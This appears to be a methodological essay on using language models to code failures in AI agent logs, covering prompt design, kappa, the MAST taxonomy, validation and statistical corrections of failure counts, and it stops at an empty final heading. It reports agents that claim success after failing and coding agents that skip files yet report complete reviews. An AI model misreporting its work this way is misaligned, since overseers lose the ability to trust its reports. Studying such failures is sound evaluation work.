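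Few other codes are likely to reach 99%, because refusals are unusually explicit. The agent often apologises in plain words, whereas "outdated source" requires the coder to connect two documents and a calculation. Even the refusal prompt doesn't specify whether a partial refusal counts as a yes, and the revised definition doesn't separate agents that are unwilling to try from those that believe a puzzle is impossible.

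An analyst with several codes can put them all in one prompt or split them across several. Separate prompts cost more, and the evidence on whether they help is mixed. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, a study of agents on 54 benchmarks, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) got worse results with one call per code than with several codes in a single prompt. One possible reason is that a model given only the code "outdated source" can't compare it with "wrong tool chosen", which may fit better. If cost or length forces a split, codes that people often confuse should stay in the same prompt.

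The number of labels allowed per run also affects the counts. Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, had a model choose the single most appropriate of seven categories and told it to prefer root causes to surface errors. The shares then add up to 100%, but a run in which the agent used an old policy and also forgot an email is counted under only one of them. Luan and colleagues instead had annotators mark every category that applied and then choose a primary one, which records all the failures and still allows a table of single labels. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) points out that such a table means less when a larger share of cases have several labels. If the coder works through the categories in order and stops at the first match, the paper recommends repeating the analysis with the order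 reversed.

The list should also include "other", with a request to describe the failure, so that the analyst finds out when the codebook is incomplete.

Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation before the label, because the label is then more likely to be based on the reasoning, and any confusion about the prompt becomes visible. The benefit is smaller for models that already reason before they answer. They also want the coder to cite the relevant passages, since coders sometimes report content that isn't in the log. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues' coder returns only the category name, which a program can read easily but a person can't check. With separate fields for the explanation, the cited steps and the label, a program can still read the output and a person can check it.

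Yes/no labels are the safest default. Dubois and colleagues have the impression that models are more reliable at yes/no labelling than at counting, and note that scores on a scale sometimes bunch at particular values, such as the two ends. They also advise putting everything that affects a label's meaning in its codebook entry instead of the surrounding prompt. People and the model then work from the same definition.

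An analyst has to decide whether to tell the coder that the run failed. A coder that knows the outcome may look harder for mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* therefore withheld the outcome when coding 500 successful runs for comparison with the failed ones. That comparison is worth copying because it shows which mistakes are just as common in successful runs.

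### Agreement and kappa

Suppose that a coder checks 1,000 runs for outdated sources, and that people have labelled all 1,000 as well:

| | Failure present | Failure absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 111 | 69 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 792 | 820 |
| Total | 139 | 861 | 1,000 |

The coder agrees with the people on 903 runs, or 90%. This sounds better than it is, because most runs don't contain the failure and a coder that never flagged anything would agree on 86%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the coder's flags had no connection with the human labels, both would be positive in $0.180\times0.139=2.5\%$ of runs and both negative in $0.820\times0.861=70.6\%$, so they would agree on 73.1% by chance. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

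$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.903-0.731}{1-0.731}\approx0.64$$

Recall is $111/139$, or 80%, but precision is $111/180$, or 62%. The raw count of 180 is almost 30% above the true count of 139. In general, the raw count divided by the true count equals recall divided by precision, so a coder gets the total right whenever recall equals precision, even if it gets many individual runs wrong.

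*CheckerBench* (2026) comes close to this. Claude Opus 5 judged 600 items that three people had also labelled. It labelled 334 items positive, compared with 332 by the people's majority vote, but disagreed with that vote on 44 items. Agreement was 92.7%, only slightly higher than in the invented example, but kappa was 0.85 because the labels were nearly balanced and chance agreement was therefore only 50.6%.

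The same coder can therefore have very different scores on different sets of runs. The table shows a coder that finds 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 8% of the other runs:

| True share of runs with the failure | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Raw count per 1,000 | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 91% | 440 | 500 |
| 13.9% | 90% | 0.64 | 62% | 180 | 139 |
| 2% | 92% | 0.26 | 17% | 94 | 20 |

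As the failure becomes rarer, agreement rises, but precision falls sharply and the raw count becomes nearly five times too high. A validation report that gives only percentage agreement is therefore almost useless for rare failures.

### MAST

The best-known codebook for agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 logs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent systems that wrote programs or solved maths problems. They used open coding and kept comparing new observations with earlier ones until they found no new failure types. Each expert spent over 20 hours on the analysis.

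Three experts then applied the draft independently to five logs, discussed their disagreements, and changed, merged, added or removed codes. They did this three times, with about ten hours of discussion in total. Their kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. The result was 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | Breaks the task's requirements or constraints | 11.8% |
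| System design | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | Needlessly repeats completed steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | Loses recent context and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without good reason | 2.2% |
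| Inter-agent misalignment | Fail to ask for clarification | Goes ahead with unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | Drifts away from the objective | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | Does not share information that another agent needs | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | Disregards another agent's information or advice | 1.9% |
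| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts differently from its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Omits some or all checks of the result | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | Checks the result inadequately | 9.1% |

The failure-code shares come from 1,642 runs, nearly all of which an LLM labelled. They add up to 100% even though a run can have several codes, so they must be shares of all labels. Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of labels, but it did not necessarily occur in 15.7% of runs.

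The coder was OpenAI's o1, which read the log and the definitions, either with or without examples from logs that people had labelled:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 89% | 68% | 62% | 0.58 |
| With examples | 94% | 83% | 77% | 0.77 |

Adding examples to the prompt clearly helped. The 94% accuracy, combined with the precision and recall, implies that only about 16% of the yes/no decisions concerned a real failure. A coder that always answered "no" would therefore have scored about 84%, which makes the 94% less impressive.

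The test was also small, because its held-out logs came from agreement studies that covered only 21 logs. With 14 decisions per log, that is at most 294 decisions, of which about 46 would be real failures, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. A code as rare as information withholding may not have appeared in the test, so o1's accuracy on it is unknown. Cemri and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.63 between failure modes with similar symptoms, and they warn that an automatic coder might confuse such modes.

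The researchers tried the finished codebook on two further systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, and report a kappa of 0.79. The paper's introduction presents this as a check of the LLM coder, but the detailed account describes another round of labelling by people. This result is therefore evidence that people can apply the codes to new systems.

Later studies partly re-test these agreement figures. Luan and colleagues condensed MAST into four categories, and three people who applied them independently reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two coders) of 0.62 on the primary category. That is well below the earlier 0.88 despite the shorter list, though choosing one primary category may be harder than marking everything that applies. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied all 14 modes to failed runs, reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. This isn't directly comparable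 with o1's 94%, which includes every correct "no".

MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that several MAST codes can occur only if agents communicate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that conversation resets, lost history and step repetition, as MAST defines them, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. A system with no failures labelled under these codes may be unable to fail in those ways.

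Several of MAST's creators have since argued that each system needs its own codebook. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models generate codes from a system's own logs. The codebooks for six domains had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.14. They also tested the method on 117 logs that experts had labelled with 20 hand-written categories. A panel of four models matched the experts' labels with a kappa of 0.68 when it used generated codes and 0.52 when it used the hand-written ones. These scores measure agreement on broad areas of failure, and agreement on individual codes may well be lower.

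When a coding agent reviewed its own work against a list of failure codes, it solved 35 of 50 tasks with the generated codes and 34 with MAST, the fixed list. MAST is therefore a reasonable starting point, especially for comparing results with other studies, but a developer who wants to fix a particular system will probably need to add codes.

### Validating a coder

The analyst needs to test a coder on the same codes and logs it will be used for. The people who provide the labels should work blind, as they should when checking groups. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a second annotator practised on separate material and then labelled 280 items without seeing earlier labels or model outputs. The paper reports agreement between people separately from agreement between a person and a model.

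A second person should relabel part of the sample to check whether the category is too vague. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, two people working from a short definition had an agreement score of 0.66, so the category was usable.

Shi and colleagues' two annotators also reached an average agreement of 0.66, on 200 runs and 12 failure modes, but agreement was below 0.5 for six of the modes. The researchers combine those six into "others" when they report results. Their LLM coder, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 0.51 with the final human labels, and they then used it to code 6,028 runs. Counts from a coder with that level of agreement could be badly wrong without correction.

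Checking whether two models agree takes less work than collecting human labels but can't replace them. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models had an agreement score of 0.60 on labels where people scored only 0.17. The models may have shared an interpretation of the labels, but nobody had established that it was correct.

The sample must include runs that the coder didn't flag, since only these can reveal misses. It also needs enough difficult cases. In an early sample for *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, which covered six languages, the model gave positive labels in 62.1% of cases and people did in 58.6%, but they often disagreed about individual cases (kappa was only 0.28). The sample also failed to show a systematic difference between the model and the people, because the first labels to come back were for the languages that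 models handled best. A similar mistake with agent logs would be to validate a coder on short runs because people finish reading them sooner.

Analysts usually improve the prompt after seeing the coder's mistakes, which makes the score on those runs too optimistic. They should therefore set aside some labelled runs and score the coder on them only once, after the last change. Shi and colleagues found that tightening a definition could over-correct, so a rule meant to remove false flags can start to exclude real failures.

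Analysts need to validate the coder again when they change the model, even if the prompt stays the same. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models given identical inputs and definitions still assigned different failure types. A hosted model may also change when the analyst has changed nothing, so it is worth rerunning the coder on the validation set from time to time.

Recall is usually the hardest figure to estimate. If outdated-source failures occur in 13.9% of runs, a random sample of 200 runs would contain about 28 of them. If the coder finds 22 of the 28, recall is 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 90%. Barke and colleagues needed 22 minutes per run for full annotation. At that rate, labelling 200 runs would take about 73 hours, though checking a single code should be faster.

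### Two ways to correct a count

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They describe the test by its sensitivity, also called recall, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. In the example of 1,000 runs, sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is $792/861$, or 0.92.

The share of runs that the coder flags, $q$, comes partly from real failures and partly from false alarms. If $p$ is the true share of runs with the failure, then

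$$q=\text{Se}\,p+(1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for $p$ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p=\frac{q+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}=\frac{0.18+0.92-1}{0.80+0.92-1}=\frac{0.10}{0.72}\approx13.9\%$$

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in specificity. It would be 11.4% if specificity were 0.90 and 16.2% if it were 0.94. For a rare failure, the formula can give a negative number.

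The other correction uses error rates among flagged and unflagged runs. In the example, 61.7% of flagged runs contain the failure, and so do 3.4% of unflagged runs:

$$p=0.18\times0.617+0.82\times0.034\approx13.9\%$$

Both corrections recover the true figure exactly here because people labelled every run. In practice, people label only a sample, and which correction is valid depends on how the analyst chose that sample.

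| Runs that people label | Sensitivity and specificity | Rates among flagged and unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all runs | Yes | Yes |
| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged runs | Only after weighting | Yes |
| Runs already known to have or lack the failure | Yes | No |
| Flagged runs only | No | No |

Using the wrong correction can produce an impossible estimate. Suppose the analyst labels 100 flagged runs, of which 62 contain the failure, and 100 unflagged runs, of which three do. Weighting these two failure rates by the shares of all runs that were flagged and unflagged gives $0.18\times0.62+0.82\times0.03=13.6\%$, which is close to the true rate. But an analyst who calculates sensitivity directly from the 200 labels gets $62/65$, or 95%, which is too high because unflagged runs make up only half the sample but 82% of all runs. Specificity calculated the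 same way is 72%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate is then −15%.

Weighting solves this by counting each of the 100 flagged runs as 1.8 of the original 180, and each of the 100 unflagged runs as 8.2 of the original 820. Sensitivity is then $111.6/136.2$, or 82%. Misses need careful reading because one more or one fewer miss among the 100 unflagged runs changes the corrected count by about eight.

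The true failure rates among flagged and unflagged runs don't transfer to other sets of runs. Suppose a repair reduces the overall failure rate to 5% and the coder's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The coder will flag 11.6% of the new runs, and the Rogan–Gladen formula will correctly return 5%. Applying the old rates of 61.7% for flagged runs and 3.4% for unflagged runs gives about 10%, because a larger share of the flags are now false. An analyst who corrects the count with these rates needs new labels after the repair. Sensitivity and specificity transfer better, but only if the remaining failures are about as easy to recognise as the old ones.

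An analyst can create known cases with little effort by planting failures in logs. But planted failures are often more obvious than real ones, which makes the measured sensitivity too high.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference starts with the coder's count for all runs and uses a random sample of human labels to estimate how far off it is. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the coder flags run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_i$ be the human label. With $N$ runs in total and $n$ that people have labelled,

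$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j)$$

The second sum is over the labelled runs. Suppose people label 200 random runs and find 14 false flags and six misses. The average difference is $(6-14)/200=-4\%$, so the estimate is $18\%-4\%=14\%$. A biased coder doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction uses the human labels to measure the bias and remove it.

The gain in precision depends on the coder. If the sample of 200 runs contains 28 real failures, people's labels alone would also give 14%. Adding the coder's labels reduces the uncertainty as much as having people label about 45 more runs would. Giving the coder's labels less weight in both parts of the formula reduces it further, and with the best weight here, the estimate is as precise as one from about 335 human labels alone. For a single yes/no code, this weighted version gives the same estimate as the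 correction from flagged and unflagged runs, so an analyst who wants a simple count doesn't need special software. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for other quantities, such as the average number of repeated calls per run or the effect of log length on failure.

Design-based supervised learning handles samples in which some runs had a higher chance of selection than others. It gives each run a corrected value

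$$\tilde Y_i=f_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-f_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the run and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the analyst selected it for labelling. That probability must be known and greater than zero for every run.

In the sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, $\pi_i$ is $100/180$ for the flagged runs and $100/820$ for the others. Each of the 38 false flags lowers the total by 1.8, and each of the three misses raises it by 8.2. The corrected total is $180-68.4+24.6\approx136$, or 13.6%, as before. The value for a single run can fall outside the range 0 to 1 (a missed failure counts as 8.2), but the values are right on average. An analyst can therefore use them in a regression, for example to test whether outdated sources are more common in long runs.

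Both methods depend on selecting the runs for human labelling at random. Runs that somebody labelled because they looked interesting won't work, since nobody knows how likely each run was to be chosen. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so if the labellers consistently miss the failure, the corrected count will be too low.

### Comparing two agents

These corrections matter even when comparing two agents. If the coder has the same error rates on both, the raw counts rank the agents correctly but understate the difference between them. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92, true failure rates of 10% and 20% appear as 15.2% and 22.4%, which shrinks the difference from 10 percentage points to 7.2.

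If the coder makes more mistakes on one agent's runs, the comparison between agents can be entirely wrong. Suppose two agents each run 1,000 times and each uses an outdated source in 100 runs. The coder finds 80 of those 100 for each agent. But agent B often opens old documents just to compare them with new ones, so the coder wrongly flags 12% of its other 900 runs, compared with 2% of agent A's. The coder therefore flags 188 runs for agent B and 98 for agent A, although both agents used an outdated source equally often.

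| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 100 | 100 |
| Real failures flagged | 80 | 80 |
| False flags | 18 | 108 |
| Raw count | 98 | 188 |
| Corrected with error rates pooled across both agents | 38 | 162 |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 100 | 100 |

In the raw counts, agent B appears to fail almost twice as often as agent A. Correcting both counts with the average specificity of 0.93 makes the comparison worse, because that figure is too low for agent A and too high for agent B. More runs would only make the false difference look more certain.

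The analyst therefore needs human labels for each agent, both before and after any repair, since a new prompt can change how the agent's logs read. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) sets a safeguard of this kind in advance. The researchers will re-examine their conclusion if the human and model rates for one important group of outputs differ by more than 0.15. They had not yet collected the human labels. Setting the rule in advance is sensible, but 0.15 is a generous margin. Agent B would pass with a coder rate of 18.8% and a true rate of 10%.

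Comparing the agents takes more labels when each agent has a separate sample. With 200 randomly sampled labels per agent and error rates like those in the table, prediction-powered inference would estimate the difference between the agents to within about five percentage points.

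## How language models miscode failures

Correcting a failure count doesn't correct the labels on individual runs. Engineers use those labels to decide which logs to open and what to repair, so it helps to know what kinds of labelling errors a model tends to make. Much of the best evidence comes from planted faults, where researchers take a sound run, change one thing and test whether a model detects the change.

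### Faults reported in sound runs

Asking a model what went wrong implies that something did. The model may then report a harmless detail, such as a redundant lookup, as a failure, or code a check as skipped only because it isn't visible.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this on a simulated customer-support desk, with 100 sound runs and 300 runs that each contained one planted fault, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. The main measure is paired discrimination, which is how much more often a judge flags the faulty runs than the sound runs they came from:

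$$\Delta=\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{faulty run})-\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{its sound original})$$

| Judge | Recall | Sound runs flagged | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reading only the request and the reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, told to check each step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| The same, majority of three answers | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |

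The 8B model had the highest recall of the four, but it flagged nearly everything. The 14B model that checked each step flagged none of the 100 fault-free runs in the test. With so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had a fault, only about 55% of its flags would be correct.

A judge also raises more false alarms when it can see less. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in verified runs where agents worked with patient records. The faults included doses ten times too high and skipped laboratory tests. Six open-weight models judged the runs, each time with different parts of the log in view. These are the averages when the prompt told them to examine each step:

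| What the judge read | $\Delta$, final answer unchanged by the fault | $\Delta$, final answer changed | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the tool outputs | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Without the tool outputs, the logs showed that an agent had ordered a drug but not whether the patient's results justified it, and the judges flagged 39% of the sound runs. Removing tool outputs to shorten a log is likely to cause similar errors. MedGemma, despite its medical training, did worse than the general-purpose model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

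To measure how often a coder raises false alarms, an analyst needs some runs that are known to be sound. Passing the benchmark doesn't prove that a run is sound, since the original grader in Ghafouri's study accepted all 38 runs from which a required laboratory test had been removed. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal. Such copies are easy to make, and a coder that flags many of them is responding to differences that don't matter.

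### Failures that read like successes

Some failed runs contain no error message and end with a statement that everything is done. If the mistake is a missing action, the log may contain no suspicious passage for a coder to find.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families. In the domains where only the agent could act, 44% to 52% of failures were false successes, in which the agent reported success after failing. The share was 3% in a domain where a simulated user could check the result. On AppWorld, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. Longer reasoning did not prevent false successes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate in the customer-service runs, at 79%, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim of completion instead of verifying it.

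Language models miss many failures when they read agent logs. Atla had a model read whole τ-Bench logs and predict which runs had failed, and it caught 55% of the failures. It caught 72% when it also received step-by-step notes on the run. Atla doesn't give the false-alarm rate for either method, so some of the gain may come from flagging more runs. Naagarajan and Streif report that a judge performed close to chance on silent failures.

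A model that reads every step can still miss faults in the final message if it isn't asked to check that message. Mohammadi created one type of fault by adding an invented promise to the agent's reply. The 14B model that checked each step flagged one of the four promises every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. The instruction to check the steps had made it very good at finding procedural faults, but it seems to have barely checked the reply. A separate question about the final message would probably help, such as one asking the model to list each claim and find the tool output that supports it.

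Where possible, a program should compare the claim with the state of the database. Ghafouri combined the model judges with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record, and together they detected 97% of the planted faults. The test was favourable because the checker's rules cover many of the kinds of fault Ghafouri planted.

Silent failures matter most in logs from live use, where no benchmark has already separated the failed runs from the rest. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of the defects that a model judge misses in live transaction agents, argues for using the judge's measured miss rate to correct the agent's reported quality. Publishing the miss rate next to an uncorrected score leaves readers to correct the score themselves.

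### The agent's own explanation

A log contains both what the agent did and what it said it did, and a coder can easily confuse the two. If the refund agent had written "I have checked the current policy", a coder might have recorded that as fact, even though the agent had opened the 2024 policy.

Agents' reports about their own work are often wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The paper also cites a study in which agents reported an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An agent's failure to mention a problem is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

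Text written by an agent can mislead the model that grades it. In Ghafouri's experiment, adding the agent's reasoning to a log that already had the tool calls and outputs brought no overall improvement. It also lowered detection of misreported clinical values, which were already the hardest faults to detect, by 0.18. A likely reason is that the reasoning repeats the wrong value and makes it look consistent with the answer.

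Deleting the reasoning from every log would be a mistake, however. Mohammadi cites work in which monitors that read a model's reasoning far outperformed monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. The reasoning may also be the only evidence of why an agent chose a particular document. An analyst can have the coder first establish what happened from the tool calls and outputs, then give it the agent's messages to answer questions about motive. Where a message contradicts a tool output, the coder should rely on the output.

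### Claims the log does not support

A model that lacks evidence may invent a plausible substitute. One example comes from interviews rather than agent logs. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, re-examines a test from September 2024 in which Tanisha Jowsey and colleagues had Microsoft's Copilot analyse data from published studies. For one study, Copilot attributed eight quotations to participants, of which seven were fabricated and one was altered. In the original publication, 57 of 60 quotations were verbatim.

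De Paoli objects that this was a poor test. The researchers asked Copilot to do all six phases of the analysis on the whole dataset in one prompt, which they barely revised. He is probably right that smaller tasks would have produced better results. But the test is still a useful warning, because people who analyse agent logs are tempted to do the same.

Hallucination also affects tools built for logs. *InconLens* (2026), which describes a system for comparing runs of the same agent, names it as one of the system's two main limitations. The system's model makes a series of judgements about each run, and later judgements sometimes corrected earlier mistakes. This offers some protection, but only if the later part of the log contains evidence against the mistake.

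If an explanation would fit almost any failed run, the language model may have invented it. *Insights Generator* (2026) tries to prevent such explanations with a prompt that requires each piece of evidence to include the run's identifier, a verbatim quotation and two or three sentences on the specific mechanism in that run.

Dubois and colleagues note that LLM coders do better on explicit signals than on subtle ones. A model can find "command not found" by matching the text, but it has to interpret the log to identify overconfidence, which makes it more likely to invent something.

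### One cause for a run with several

Many prompts ask for "the root cause" and provide one field for the answer. A model that finds one plausible cause then has no instruction to look for others and nowhere to record them. Most traces in TRAIL contain more than one marked error, so this can affect a large share of runs.

Suppose the shop's agent fails in 100 runs. In 40 its only error is using an outdated policy, in 20 its only error is not emailing the customer, and in 40 it makes both errors. A coder that labels every run with both errors as a policy failure will report 80 policy failures and 20 missing emails. The developer repairs the policy search and expects 20 failures to remain, but 60 runs still fail because the agent doesn't send the email. A repair that fixes far fewer runs than the developer expected from the coder's count is a sign of this miscoding.

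A language model asked to find every error may list the consequences of one mistake as separate causes. *FALAT* (2026) uses a prompt that separates them by having the model assign each suspicious step a role. A "root cause" introduces an error independently, while a "propagation" step carries an existing error forward. The model must also give arguments for and against each candidate instead of simply confirming its first diagnosis.

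FALAT uses this prompt to choose one decisive step and compares only steps within two places of the first guess. To code failures, it makes more sense to apply the roles to every suspicious step and allow several root causes. In the shop example, the wrong calculation would count as propagation of the policy error, but the missing email would be a second root cause.

### Preference for the coder's own family

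Models used to grade single answers tend to favour their own answers, and Mohammadi lists this self-preference among the well-documented faults of such graders. That research covers grading answers, not coding failures in agent logs, but the effect could plausibly carry over. A model that codes failures may rate familiar wording too highly. If the agent is built on a related model, the coding model may also have the same gaps in knowledge and so miss the agent's mistake.

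A difference in the raw counts doesn't prove self-preference, because one agent may simply fail more often. The test needs coders from both families, as in this invented example:

| Share of runs flagged | Agent from family X | Agent from family Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coder from family X | 20% | 30% |
| Coder from family Y | 26% | 28% |

Both coders flag agent Y more often than agent X, by ten percentage points with coder X and two with coder Y. This is what we would expect if each coder under-reported failures by agents from its own model family. We would need human labels to tell which gap is closer to the truth.

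Others could copy the design of Ghafouri's experiment. The runs come from gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, and the judges include models from both families plus two Gemma models, which produced none of the runs. The faults were planted, so the right answers are known and a lenient judge can't be mistaken for an accurate one.

The simplest precaution when comparing agents from different companies is to use a coder from a company that built none of them. If that isn't possible, the analyst can code the same runs with two models from different families and have people read the runs where the models disagree. This won't reveal errors that both models make.

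### Rare failures lost in general themes

A model that summarises many notes at once tends to describe what most of them share. Atla found that a single prompt produced vague patterns. In the Copilot test, the interviews covered 12 parents and 21 practitioners. Copilot returned eight themes, all about the parents, whereas the original researchers had found ten themes and 18 subthemes across both groups. A model that omits the larger of two groups can easily miss a failure that occurs in five of 1,000 runs.

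Strict evidence requirements can make this worse. The prompt in *Insights Generator* requires at least eight to ten pieces of evidence for each finding and forbids generalising from a comparison of fewer than 20 runs. These are sensible safeguards against overinterpretation, but if a failure has only five examples, the model would have to leave it out or add runs that don't belong. An analyst can avoid this by letting the model list rare failures separately, with as few as one example each.

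An analyst can also easily check what the themes leave out by listing the agents, tasks and error messages in the sample and looking for any that appear in no theme. The same check on the interviews would have shown that the practitioners were missing.

### Errors that depend on the case

Once a code exists, models tend to make the opposite mistake and apply it too often. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compared how GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 2 and trained sociologists coded interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their children. Each prompt contained a detailed definition and four worked examples, but the models still overused most of the 19 codes.

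Overuse varied from code to code, which distorted comparisons. Secular aspirations were about three times as common as religious ones in GPT-3.5's coding, but about 1.2 times as common in the sociologists' coding.

The errors also depended on who was being interviewed, which Ashwin and colleagues call bias. In the sociologists' labels, low educational ambitions were significantly more common among refugees than among hosts, but in GPT-3.5's labels they were slightly more common among hosts. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels were more accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.54 compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5, and showed this bias on only one of the 19 codes.

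These models are old, and the interviews were machine-translated and concerned a community that probably appears rarely in training data. Ashwin and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version online in May 2025, which lists Llama 3 among its keywords and reaches the same conclusion. It isn't an independent replication, because the researchers and interviews are the same. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) offers similar evidence from other material, although it also cites studies in which models matched or exceeded people at labelling text.

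In agent logs, the type of run corresponds to the speaker's background. A coder might be accurate on short runs but overuse a code on long ones, and a developer would then conclude that long tasks cause that failure. Ashwin and colleagues' test works here too. For each human-labelled run, the analyst subtracts the human label from the coder's label, then checks whether the average difference varies with the agent, the task or the length of the log. If the difference averages 2 percentage points on short runs and 9 on long ones, the raw counts for the two groups are not comparable.

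### LLM hacking

The choice of coder can also change the conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" to mean that the choice of model, prompt or settings leads a researcher to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

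A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not (a Type I error), missed one that they did show (Type II), or reversed its direction (Type S). The overall risk is

$$\text{risk}=\frac{\text{Type I}+\text{Type II}+\text{Type S}}{2}$$

where the Type I rate is a share of the hypotheses with no real difference, and the other two are shares of those with one. The risk was 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. A researcher who ignored the data and always reported "no difference" would also score 50%, because the Type I rate would be 0 and the Type II rate 1. The smallest models' labels were therefore no more useful for this purpose than no labels at all.

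Baumann and colleagues found that someone who wanted a particular result could often get it by choosing among the models and prompts. These choices could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them.

The results suggest that a better prompt is unlikely to solve this. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, and the model's accuracy accounted for 8%. The strongest predictor was how close the result was to the threshold for significance, and near that threshold almost 70% of conclusions were wrong. Only a few labels need to change for a borderline result to cross the threshold, so a few paraphrases can be enough to change a result even though no style of prompt is reliably better.

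The figures probably overstate the risk for a careful analyst today. GPT-4o was the best-known model in the study, and the models could write at most 20 tokens, too few to explain a label before giving it. The study also counts a change from just under the threshold to just over it as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimated difference barely changes. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which made the labelling easier than it would be in practice, and none of the texts were agent logs.

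With only 100 human labels and no model labels, tests found a false difference for about 10% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Adding model labels without a correction raised this to between 30% and 40%. Two correction methods, design-based supervised learning and a similar one, reduced false differences to the intended level, but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With few human labels, a corrected estimate has a wide margin of error and often can't confirm a real difference, but this is better than confidently reporting one that doesn't exist.

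The risk of choosing a prompt for the result it gives is greatest when comparing agent failures before and after a repair. A developer might try five prompts and keep the one that shows the expected improvement, believing it is the most accurate. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried. The developer should choose the model and prompt using only validation runs, before seeing the comparison. Repeating the final comparison with a second model would show whether the result depends on which model codes the failures.

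### The case against automated coding

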